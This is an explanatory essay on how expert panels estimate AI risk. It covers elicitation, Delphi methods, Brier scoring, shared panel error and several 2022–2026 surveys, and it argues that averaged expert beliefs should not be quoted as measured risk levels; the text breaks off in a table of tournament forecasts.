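# Expert panels on AI risk: perceived likelihood and actual risk levels

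## What expert panels are and what their probabilities mean

An expert panel on AI risk is a group of specialists whom researchers ask how likely various harms from artificial intelligence are and how bad they would be. The structured procedure for obtaining their judgments is called expert elicitation. Granger Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process", often in the form of probabilities.

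*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of the largest such panels, which surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries in late 2025 about 24 kinds of harm. For each one within their expertise, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, covering the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The average probability of catastrophe, assuming no new safeguards, was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 harms.

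Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that their percentages summarise expert belief rather than real-world frequencies, but such figures are easy to quote as if they were measurements.

### Why researchers ask experts

Road safety analysts start from counts of past crashes. An event's base rate is the share of past cases in which it happened, so if it rained on 3 of the last 10 days, the base rate of rain is 30%. Many harms from AI have no comparable record of past cases. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that researchers have made very few direct measurements of the harm that large language models do. Some feared events, such as people losing control of an AI system, have no precedent by definition. Others, such as cyberattacks in which criminals use AI, have precedents that may no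 longer be a good guide. Developers test what their models can do, but Murray and colleagues regard capability as an indicator of risk rather than a measure of it, so somebody still has to judge how a test score translates into harm.

Data is scarcer for some risks than for others. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks on their list already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Panellists can consult the history of cybercrime, but they have much less history to draw on for AI systems that have dangerous capabilities or pursue goals their makers did not intend. They also disagreed more about those risks.

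The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* treats elicitation as a way to weigh and combine what people already know when collecting more data or building a better model is impractical. Elicitation does not make up for missing knowledge, and Morgan warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to scientific research.

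### Hazard, exposure, probability, severity and risk

Everyday speech blurs the differences between hazard, exposure, probability, severity and risk, which a patch of ice on a pavement can illustrate. The ice is the hazard, the thing that can do harm. Exposure is how many people walk over it, say 200 in a morning. If one walker in a hundred slips, each has a 1% probability of falling, and an average of two people fall each morning. Severity is how bad a fall is, from a bruise to a broken hip. Risk includes both probability and severity. If one fall in twenty breaks a bone, the ice causes an average of one fracture every ten mornings.

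These distinctions matter because different remedies affect different parts of a risk. Grit lowers the probability of a slip, while a barrier across the pavement removes the exposure but leaves the hazard in place. When the NRC assesses the risk from reactors, it considers both the probability of an accident and its consequences.

Suppose a neighbour looks out at an icy street and says there is a one-in-five chance that somebody will break a bone today. That is a perceived likelihood, while the hospital's count of fractures from falls on ice is a measured hazard. The risk level is how probable and how severe the harm is, as far as counts, models and later outcomes can establish it, and the neighbour may have it badly wrong. An AI panel's probabilities are also perceived likelihoods. The panellists know far more about their subject than the neighbour does about ice, but they often have nothing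 like hospital records to check their estimates against.

### Two meanings of probability

A probability can mean a long-run frequency. If engineers watch thousands of identical valves and one in a thousand fails each year, the valves have a failure rate of 0.1% a year, regardless of what anyone believes. A probability can also mean a degree of belief, which is how strongly a particular person expects something to happen, given their evidence. The NRC guidance reserves this second meaning for events so rare that nobody can observe their frequency.

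Philosophers have tried to define degrees of belief exactly in terms of bets. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, you believe in an event to degree 10% if you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 10 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. (Strictly, prices are measured in units of value to you, since a pound means more to a poor person than to a rich one.) Bets also provide a test of consistency. Anyone whose probabilities break the rules of arithmetic, for instance by giving "rain or snow" a lower probability than the sum for rain and snow as separate outcomes, will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Panellists can pass this test and still disagree widely, with one giving 1% and another 40%.

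The betting account of probability also works poorly for the most catastrophic events. Before the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. We can infer little about his beliefs from the amount he staked, because he could never have spent the winnings.

When a panel gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, that figure is an average of its members' degrees of belief. It cannot be a measured frequency, because the period from 2025 to 2030 happens only once. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average in the study by Saeri and colleagues was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how much the average might have changed with a somewhat different set of panellists, not how high or low the chance of catastrophe itself could be.

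Panellists also do not always understand the numbers they write down. In one NRC project, the experts had to judge failure rates of about one per hundred million hours, or one in more than 11,000 years of running for a single valve. Most of them did not usually work with such low probabilities, so the facilitator used a chart of Americans' lifetime odds of dying from various causes to give them a sense of scale. In another project, some experts admitted writing down numbers without knowing what the numbers meant. They gave more consistent estimates after training on very low probabilities.

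### Calibration

Probabilities for single events can still be judged as a group, by comparing them with how often the events happen. A forecaster whose probabilities match those frequencies is well calibrated. If such a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, about 10 should happen. If the events are independent, luck could easily make the number anything from 5 to 15.

Weather forecasters were among the first to check their forecasts this way. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 forecasts of rain with what happened. In the table, the middle column shows what good calibration would require at the midpoint of each band, and the last column gives Brier's results as a rate per hundred.

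| Stated chance of rain | Wet occasions per 100, if well calibrated | Wet occasions per 100, in Brier's record |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | about 10 | 7 |
| 20–39% | about 30 | 10 |
| 40–59% | about 50 | 29 |
| 60–79% | about 70 | 40 |
| 80–100% | about 90 | 50 |

Rain was more common when the forecast probability was higher, so the forecasts were informative, but nearly all of them were too high. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained half the time. A panel on AI could similarly rank the dangers in a sensible order but give each one double the probability it should. Readers couldn't detect that error from the ranking alone.

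### The Brier score

Brier also proposed a way to score forecasts, and it remains the best-known one. In its simplest form the score for a single forecast is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared error for "no rain", so it gives exactly twice these values and runs from 0 to 2.)

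Brier worried that forecasters would game the scoring system by reporting probabilities they didn't believe. Squaring the error removes the incentive to do this. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

The score also reflects how well a forecaster distinguishes events that happen from those that don't, which calibration does not measure. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says 30% every day has perfect calibration and scores 0.21, but the forecasts don't distinguish the wet days from the dry ones. Another forecaster says 80% on the three wet days and 10% on the seven dry ones. By the strict test, the second forecaster has worse calibration, because it rained every time the forecast was 80%, but the score is 0.019, about eleven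 times better.

### Why rare events make a poor test

All this works for rain because rain is common and forecasts are many. Consider instead two panellists who judge the same catastrophe, one giving it 1% and the other 10%. Their answers differ by a factor of ten, which could easily decide whether a government acts. These are the scores they would receive:

| Stated probability | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
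|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If nothing happens, both panellists look excellent, and less than one hundredth of a point separates them.

This happens because the outcome itself carries little information, not because of how the forecasts are scored. A period without a catastrophe is 99% likely if the first panellist is right and 90% likely if the second is, so it favours the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. An observer who began with equal trust in the two should then favour the first by about 52 to 48. The observer would need to see 32 independent events of this kind all fail to happen before the odds reached 20 to 1. A catastrophe would be far more informative, shifting the odds by ten to one towards the second panellist, who said 10%.

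Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 harms at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. If the harms are independent, an outcome in which none of them does so would be between five and six times as likely if every probability were 1% as if every probability were 10%. They are probably not independent, as Saeri and colleagues note, so the evidence would be weaker. Many questions put to AI panels are even harder to settle because they concern a rate under stated assumptions, such as how often an attacker of a given skill would get into a given kind of network. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) observe in *Scalable Delphi* that any one outcome is consistent with a wide range of such rates. A few years without catastrophe would therefore not show that the panellist who said 1% was right.

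### Where the methods came from

The RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which panellists answer repeated anonymous questionnaires and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and later rounds narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. heise online dates the report to 1951, while Dalkey later placed the introduction of controlled feedback in 1953. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave the aim as the most reliable consensus of opinion. The experts in the bombing study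 did move closer to agreement, but nobody could tell whether their later answers were more accurate.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) placed the products of a panel between knowledge and speculation, in a region he called "opinion", and warned that any statement in it has a reasonable chance of being false. His experiments found that anonymous feedback improved group estimates more often than not, but the subjects were university students answering almanac questions. Another RAND author, Sackman (1974), called the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*. Dalkey's student experiments do little to answer that criticism when specialists are forecasting events decades away.

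Nuclear engineers used expert judgment to estimate probabilities where failure records were thin. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Norman Rasmussen proposed in 1972 to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident by combining the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures. Critics harshly attacked the resulting 1975 report, known as WASH-1400, and the NRC disavowed its executive summary. According to the NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, the work regained its standing only because of a major reactor accident. Later teams elicited expert judgments more carefully. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* recounts how reviewers of one large nuclear study rejected a first attempt that had relied mainly on in-house staff. The organisers then trained about 40 outside experts, interviewed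 them individually and obtained roughly 1,000 probability distributions. The reviewers liked the second attempt much better, but they were judging the procedure, and their approval could not show that the probabilities were accurate.

In the same decade, psychologists including Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began to study risk perception. They asked lay people and specialists to rate the dangers of familiar technologies and wanted to explain the ratings, which depend on more than the number of deaths.

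AI panels draw on all three traditions. Murray and colleagues used a modified Delphi procedure, citing the nuclear regulator as their precedent, to ask cybersecurity experts about one step in a chain of events leading to a cyberattack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also follows the nuclear industry in using expert judgment to estimate the values in a risk model. Saeri and colleagues ran three Delphi rounds and also asked panellists which three risks concerned them most, a question similar to the psychologists' questions. The risk of overreliance on AI or unsafe use of it ranked eighth out of 24 by concern and twentieth by severity. The two rankings come from partly different groups, because every panellist could name top concerns but only those with relevant expertise rated the severity of a given risk.

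## Deciding whether to measure beliefs or estimate a risk

Anyone planning an expert panel has to decide first whether to measure what the experts believe or to estimate how likely the harm is. Suppose a health agency hears that a new painkiller may damage the liver, and considers asking a thousand doctors how likely they think this is. The agency needs the doctors' beliefs, right or wrong, if it wants to predict how many of them will stop prescribing the drug. But to decide whether to license the drug, it needs the actual rate of liver damage, and the doctors' opinions are only one piece of evidence.

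A study can aim to report a group's beliefs faithfully or to estimate a risk accurately. These aims require different choices at nearly every step, even though the same questionnaire may look suitable for both.

| Step | Measuring beliefs | Estimating a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Define the group, draw a random sample from it, and find out how people who didn't respond differ | Recruit people who are likely to be accurate and who draw on different information, even if they are not typical of their field |
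| Question form | Any form that panellists understand in the same way, such as worries, ratings or probabilities | A probability or quantity for a precisely described event, with a deadline and a rule for deciding later whether it happened |
| Analysis | Show the spread of answers, and weight them to match the group | Combine the answers in whatever way has proved most accurate, and add data and models |
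| Validation | Repeat the survey, reword the questions, and ask panellists what they meant | Compare the figures with outcomes, and test panellists on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn |

The two aims conflict most in sampling. A survey of a profession's beliefs has failed if its respondents are mainly the people who worry most. Someone estimating a risk might reasonably prefer ten people with excellent forecasting records to a thousand typical members of the profession.

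The two aims differ just as much in how their results are validated. A report that a group of specialists gave AI catastrophe a 10% chance in 2025 will still be true if 2030 passes without one. Only better evidence about what those specialists thought could show that the report was wrong. A team can pursue both aims with one panel, but it then has to meet the requirements in both columns of the table and report two separate results.

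### Errors that panellists share

Organisers often hope that a large enough panel will turn opinion into something close to measurement. To see why it may not, think of each panellist's answer as a sum:

answer = risk level + error shared by the panel + individual error

With many panellists, individual errors, such as those caused by a misread question or an unusually gloomy temperament, tend to cancel because some are too high and others too low. A shared error remains in the average because it pushes every answer in the same direction. Panellists may have read the same reports or reacted in the same way to the wording of a question, and people who are worried about AI may be more willing to join a panel about its dangers.

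Let σ² be the variance of each panellist's total error. Its square root, σ, is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of an error. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two panellists. In this simple model ρ is also the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared error, so the shared part has variance ρσ² and each individual part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². An average over n panellists contains all of the shared error, while the variance of the individual part shrinks to (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding the two gives

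variance of the mean = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Suppose a typical panellist's estimate is off by 10 percentage points (σ = 10) and the correlation between panellists' errors is 0.3 (ρ = 0.3). The table compares such panels with panels whose members make independent errors.

| Number of panellists | Standard deviation of the mean if ρ = 0 | Standard deviation of the mean if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
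| 10 | 3.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 1.0 point | 5.5 points |
| 272 | 0.6 points | 5.5 points |

Increasing the panel from 100 people to 272 reduces the error only from 5.54 points to 5.50, and adding more people cannot bring it below 5.48. Even an infinitely large panel of this kind would be no more accurate, on average, than the average of three or four people with independent errors.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and a panel's organisers cannot work out the true value from the answers alone. If every panellist gives a figure close to 20%, they may all be right or may all have made the same mistake. The organisers can tell which only by using outside evidence, such as later outcomes or seed questions.

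Because of the shared error, a confidence interval around a panel's mean describes uncertainty about the group's average belief, not about the risk. Statisticians calculate the interval from the disagreement among panellists, which reflects individual errors. As the panel grows, the interval narrows around the group's average belief, which is the risk level plus the shared error. Someone measuring beliefs has no reason to remove the shared error, because it is part of what the group believes.

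### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues' panel of 272 specialists, run from MIT and the University of Queensland, has most of the features of a study of beliefs. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The team found them through a database of authors and conference attendees, nominations by other participants, a public form for volunteers, and professional networks. It could track responses only for the database and the nominations, through which it invited 826 people. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Nearly four in five of the panellists who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Nine worked for companies that build the most advanced AI.

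The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 panellists completed all of them. Each risk had its own group of raters, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

For each risk, panellists spread their 100 points twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, from deaths and financial loss to damage to privacy and democracy. These were the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

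| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

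"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. With pragmatic mitigations, only five of the 18 risks that had reached 10% stayed above it. Three of these are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment". None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly and acknowledge that panellists may have imagined quite different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% is therefore not an estimate of any particular policy's effect.

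The mean severity scores can also mislead, because they average the level numbers from 1 to 5 as if each step were the same size. The third level covers up to 99 deaths, and the fourth up to a million. A panellist who is certain of "substantial" harm, the third level, has the same mean score as one who splits the points equally between "negligible" and "catastrophic", though they expect very different numbers of deaths. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but their chances of catastrophe differ by almost five points.

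An error shared by the panellists could be much larger than the study's interval for dangerous capabilities suggests. If all 120 panellists who claimed expertise in this risk rated it, the interval of 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points and a standard deviation among their answers of about 27 points. If the correlation between their errors were 0.3, the shared error would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, seven times the standard error. This calculation is crude, since nobody knows the correlation and a probability cannot fall below zero, but the published interval would be the same whether the shared error was 17 points or zero.

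Even as a study of beliefs, this survey describes its panel better than it describes AI risk specialists in general. Four in five of the people whose invitations the team could track did not complete the survey, and the interval does not account for how their views might differ from those of respondents. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than their peers.

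### How the panel's beliefs became risks

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as expert belief and 10% as a descriptive reference level rather than an objective threshold. They warn that small changes to the severity definitions could move individual risks across that level. In their discussion, however, they note that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would probably trigger mandatory mitigation. They conclude that much more action is needed to reduce the risks to a tolerable level.

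The frameworks that Saeri and colleagues cite are American dam safety guidelines. Dam engineers also use expert judgment, but they normally combine it with evidence about floods, earthquakes and the structure itself in a model of how a particular dam could fail. Saeri and colleagues compared a threshold meant for that kind of estimate with an average of beliefs.

The qualification is weaker on the study's website and in its press release. The first takeaway on the website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The sentence underneath attributes this to the experts' judgment, but the word "carry" presents the probability as a property of the risks themselves. A heading in the press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026),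 puts catastrophic risks from AI "far above standard tolerability thresholds". In the release, Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, compares the figures with nuclear power and aviation, where risks at that level would be intolerable.

News outlets then introduced their own errors. The International Business Times headline *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", which turns an average probability of about 20% into a share of scientists. The average would be 20% if every panellist gave catastrophe a 20% chance, or if one in five were certain of it and the rest ruled it out. The headline also replaces the event panellists judged, a catastrophe resulting from dangerous capabilities, with the mere development of those capabilities.

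The article's opening sentence makes a different mistake by giving 20% as the chance that AI will do something catastrophic in the next five years, when that figure is for one risk out of 24. The chance that at least one of several risks occurs is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one, so a panellist who gives dangerous capabilities 20% must give AI catastrophe as a whole at least 20%. The overall chance also depends on how much the risks overlap, which is why the researchers warned in the press release against combining the figures into one total. The summary of *Los 5 riesgos de la IA que podrían volverse catastróficos* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, credits the study but not the experts' opinions, and states that 18 risks "will have" at least a 10% probability if organisations and governments stay on their current course.

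Saeri and colleagues give reasons for using the figures in policy. Governments and companies have limited resources and must decide which dangers to deal with first. Under risk management standards, they should rank risks by likelihood and impact, but for many AI risks there is little data to rank them with. The team chose specialists because it thought generalist forecasters lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. It accepts that specialists may be less well calibrated, and that they often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are generalists with proven records on short-term questions.

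There is a stronger case for using the figures to rank risks than for comparing them with a threshold. Suppose a shared error makes every figure eight percentage points too high. Correcting it would lower dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 13.5% and false information from 12.8% to 4.8%. The gap between them would stay the same, but the number of risks above 10% would drop sharply. The ranking could still be wrong, because different people rated different risks and the shared error may vary from one risk to another. Saeri and colleagues suspect, for example, that panellists could picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social change.

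Some decisions don't require an accurate estimate of the risk. If the tolerable limit for a million deaths is far below 10%, the risk could exceed it even if the panel's figures are several times too high. A regulator who would act at 1% doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1% or 10%. But the regulator does need some reason to think it isn't 0.01%, and averaging the panel's beliefs cannot provide one.

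Saeri and colleagues also make an argument for regulation that hardly depends on the percentages. Their panellists judged users and the public most vulnerable to harm, but held developers and governments most responsible for preventing it. A developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit. That is a reason for enforceable rules whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 20%. The argument does not settle which rules to adopt, and the team did not ask panellists which safeguards would work or what they would cost.

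### Asking about worries instead

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by researchers at University College London, designed to study AI researchers' opinions without asking for probabilities. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020 and emailed a random sample of 99,516 in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, or 4.3% of the number invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

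One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3.4%.

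In response to other questions, about 87% of the researchers said the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. But when choosing from a list of harms, researchers and the public agreed on the three most likely: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives in the media and in policy. The figure is good evidence of what was most on respondents' minds, but not that they thought extinction unlikely. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", and points out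 that a further group wrote about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values, which had its own category at 4.0%.

The result is therefore compatible with a survey that appears to contradict it. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, for the paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, though one of the four versions of the question produced a median of 10%. The 3% is a share of answers and the 5% is a probability, so it makes no sense to subtract one from the other or to treat either as a correction.

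The London answers are also more than two years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions, so they do not measure a trend, but they are a reason to date the 3% to summer 2024.

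More than 1,300 experts and leaders answered the latest edition of the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Perception Survey, published in January 2026. They rated how severe each risk on a long list would be over two years and over ten, including AI, wars, recessions and extreme weather. The adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list. This is clear evidence of what respondents expect, but a rank depends on what else is on the list, and AI could move up because respondents grew less worried about something else. Respondents gave no probability that anyone could later check, so the survey measures perceptions of risk, as its name suggests.

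### Should experts give probabilities at all?

O'Donovan and colleagues avoided probabilities on principle. They object that surveys like Grace and colleagues' treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. In their view, asking for a number reveals little about how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. They also advise scepticism about anyone with a political or financial stake in the technology.

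Part of this objection is about how results are presented, more than about the question itself. A single average hides disagreement, but the individual probabilities show it quite well if the researchers publish them. The panellists in the MIT study could also express uncertainty by spreading their 100 points over several levels. The complaint about framing is harder to answer, because somebody who fills in a box marked "human extinction" has accepted the survey designers' choice of what to worry about, and an open question avoids that.

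Katja Grace, who led the probability survey, gives the best reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods. Grace argues that guessing about the future is unavoidable because every policy depends on it. A government that speeds up a technology or regulates it carefully is guessing at the size of the benefits and harms. Grace thinks that, without trustworthy models, the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

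Grace also argues that the survey shows some people who work in AI do worry about existential risk, contrary to the frequent claim that none do. That claim would reassure the public if it were true. The survey would disprove it even if every respondent's risk estimate were badly wrong.

That second argument succeeds because it requires only an accurate report of beliefs. The first also requires evidence that the experts' guesses are better than the decision-maker's. Surveying thousands of experts does not provide that evidence if the respondents share an error. Grace concedes that the predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, since answers change with the wording of the question, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers.

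In Grace's survey, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines produced the same 5% median as the whole group. This is reassuring for a study of beliefs, because it means that committed worriers did not create the result by answering in greater numbers. It is less reassuring for an estimate of risk, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to have much special knowledge of it, so their agreement with everyone else adds little support to the 5% figure.

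### Does risk exist apart from human judgment?

Some scholars doubt that there is a true risk level for a panel to get right. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1999 paper, *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science*, that dangers are real but risk is a concept people invented to understand and cope with them, so there is no "objective risk" for experts to measure. In his example from American coal mining, accidental deaths between 1950 and 1970 fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. A more careful count of the dead would not settle whether mining became safer, because the answer depends on which rate one cares about.

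Realists reply that risks exist whether or not anybody perceives them. Asbestos was killing workers before their doctors suspected it. The sociologist Eugene Rosa gave a careful version of this view in 1998, defining a risk as a situation in which something people value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Rosa accepted that people's knowledge of risks is fallible and shaped by their societies, but denied that this makes the risks themselves a matter of opinion. O'Donovan and colleagues use Rosa's definition in their survey of worries, which shows that researchers can study perceptions of risk without thinking that risks are only perceptions.

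In *Risk: Objective or Subjective, Facts or Values* (2010), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that risk has both objective and subjective components, and that any account that leaves out either is inadequate. A statement about the size of a risk usually involves judgments of fact, such as how often asbestos causes cancer, and judgments of value, such as how bad a case of cancer is compared with the loss of a hundred jobs.

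Hansson's position fits AI panels best. Saeri and colleagues had to decide which political harms to rank with a million deaths, and they chose "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". They admit that some people might equate such a lock-in with more than 100 million deaths. No data could show which comparison is right, but once the scale is fixed, whether AI contributes to more than a million deaths by 2030 will not depend on what anyone thought in 2025. Slovic's argument is a good reason to state openly which harms a figure counts and how it weighs them, but it does not make all forecasts of those harms equally good.

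For events that can happen only once, the best available substitute for a long-run frequency is the probability that all the evidence supports. Careful people can disagree about that probability. A team estimating such a risk therefore has to show its evidence and reasoning, because readers cannot judge the number otherwise.

### Wording the result

In a report on beliefs, the main sentence should have the experts as its subject and include the date, the definition and the conditions. For dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues could have written:

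In late 2025, panellists who claimed expertise in dangerous AI capabilities estimated how likely these were to cause catastrophic harm on our severity scale by September 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. Their average estimate was 21.5%. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes uncertainty about the panel's average belief.

A report on risk should have the event as its subject, with a range wide enough to allow for shared errors and some evidence of how the method has performed. With invented figures, it might read:

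> We estimate a 4% probability that cyberattacks using AI will cause more than $100 billion of damage in a single year before 2031. Our range is 0.5% to 15%, which allows for errors in our data, our model and the assumptions our experts share. When we tested the method on 40 questions with known answers, our 90% ranges contained the right answer 31 times.

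## Choosing the panellists

No single profession knows everything needed to estimate AI risk. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many hospitals criminals will shut down next year using AI. Engineers who test AI systems know what the software can do to a computer network. Hospital staff know what happens to patients when the computers fail, and police who track extortion gangs have some idea how many would try. But all of these people may be poor at turning what they know into a probability.

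| Part of the question | People who know most about it | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| What can the AI system do? | Researchers who build or test such systems | How much those abilities matter outside the laboratory |
| What harm would follow? | Doctors, virologists, network defenders | How quickly AI is improving |
| Who would try it? | Police, intelligence analysts, criminologists | How hard the technical steps are |
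| How likely is it by a given date? | People with good forecasting records | The details of all of the above |

A panel's answer can depend on its members' expertise. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of them current or former officials. The press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), reports that 25 weapons specialists in the group answered extra questions on chemical and biological weapons, and 70% expected AI to meaningfully raise the risk of bioweapons development within three years. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the biosecurity adviser Melissa Hopkins, who was surprised to see more agreement than among people who build biological AI models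 or have laboratory experience. A panel on bioweapons needs both weapons specialists and laboratory scientists, since the specialists may think first of who might want such a weapon, and the scientists of how often experiments fail.

Long experience of a subject doesn't guarantee skill with probabilities either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI, and asked the same about the later step to superhuman AI. The years should get later as the probability rises, but 17 of the 111 respondents gave them in an impossible order and two more gave them exactly backwards.

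### Specialists or superforecasters

Superforecasters have practice at forecasting, and anyone can inspect their track record. They are used to combining evidence from several fields, which matters because human extinction through AI would depend on politics, industry and war as well as software. They also have less of a career stake in the answer than people who work on AI.

Superforecasters' record comes mainly from short-term questions about politics and economics, where base rates are easier to find than for future AI systems. Specialists are more likely to see which technical changes matter. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that ordinary people forecast as well as experts, or better, in some domains in tournaments funded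 by the US government. But he adds that the organisers did not look at the quality of their explanations. A minister may reasonably hesitate to act on a forecast without knowing the reasoning behind it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger's institute asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half from each group. Over four stages, they forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources, first alone and then in teams.

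The organisers wanted participants to think hard and argue well, so they gave prizes for persuasive written explanations. They could not pay for accuracy on questions about 2100, so they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting what other forecasters will say. This encourages people to study their opponents' views, but it may also reward them for correctly predicting a conventional answer that is wrong.

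| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Humans become extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

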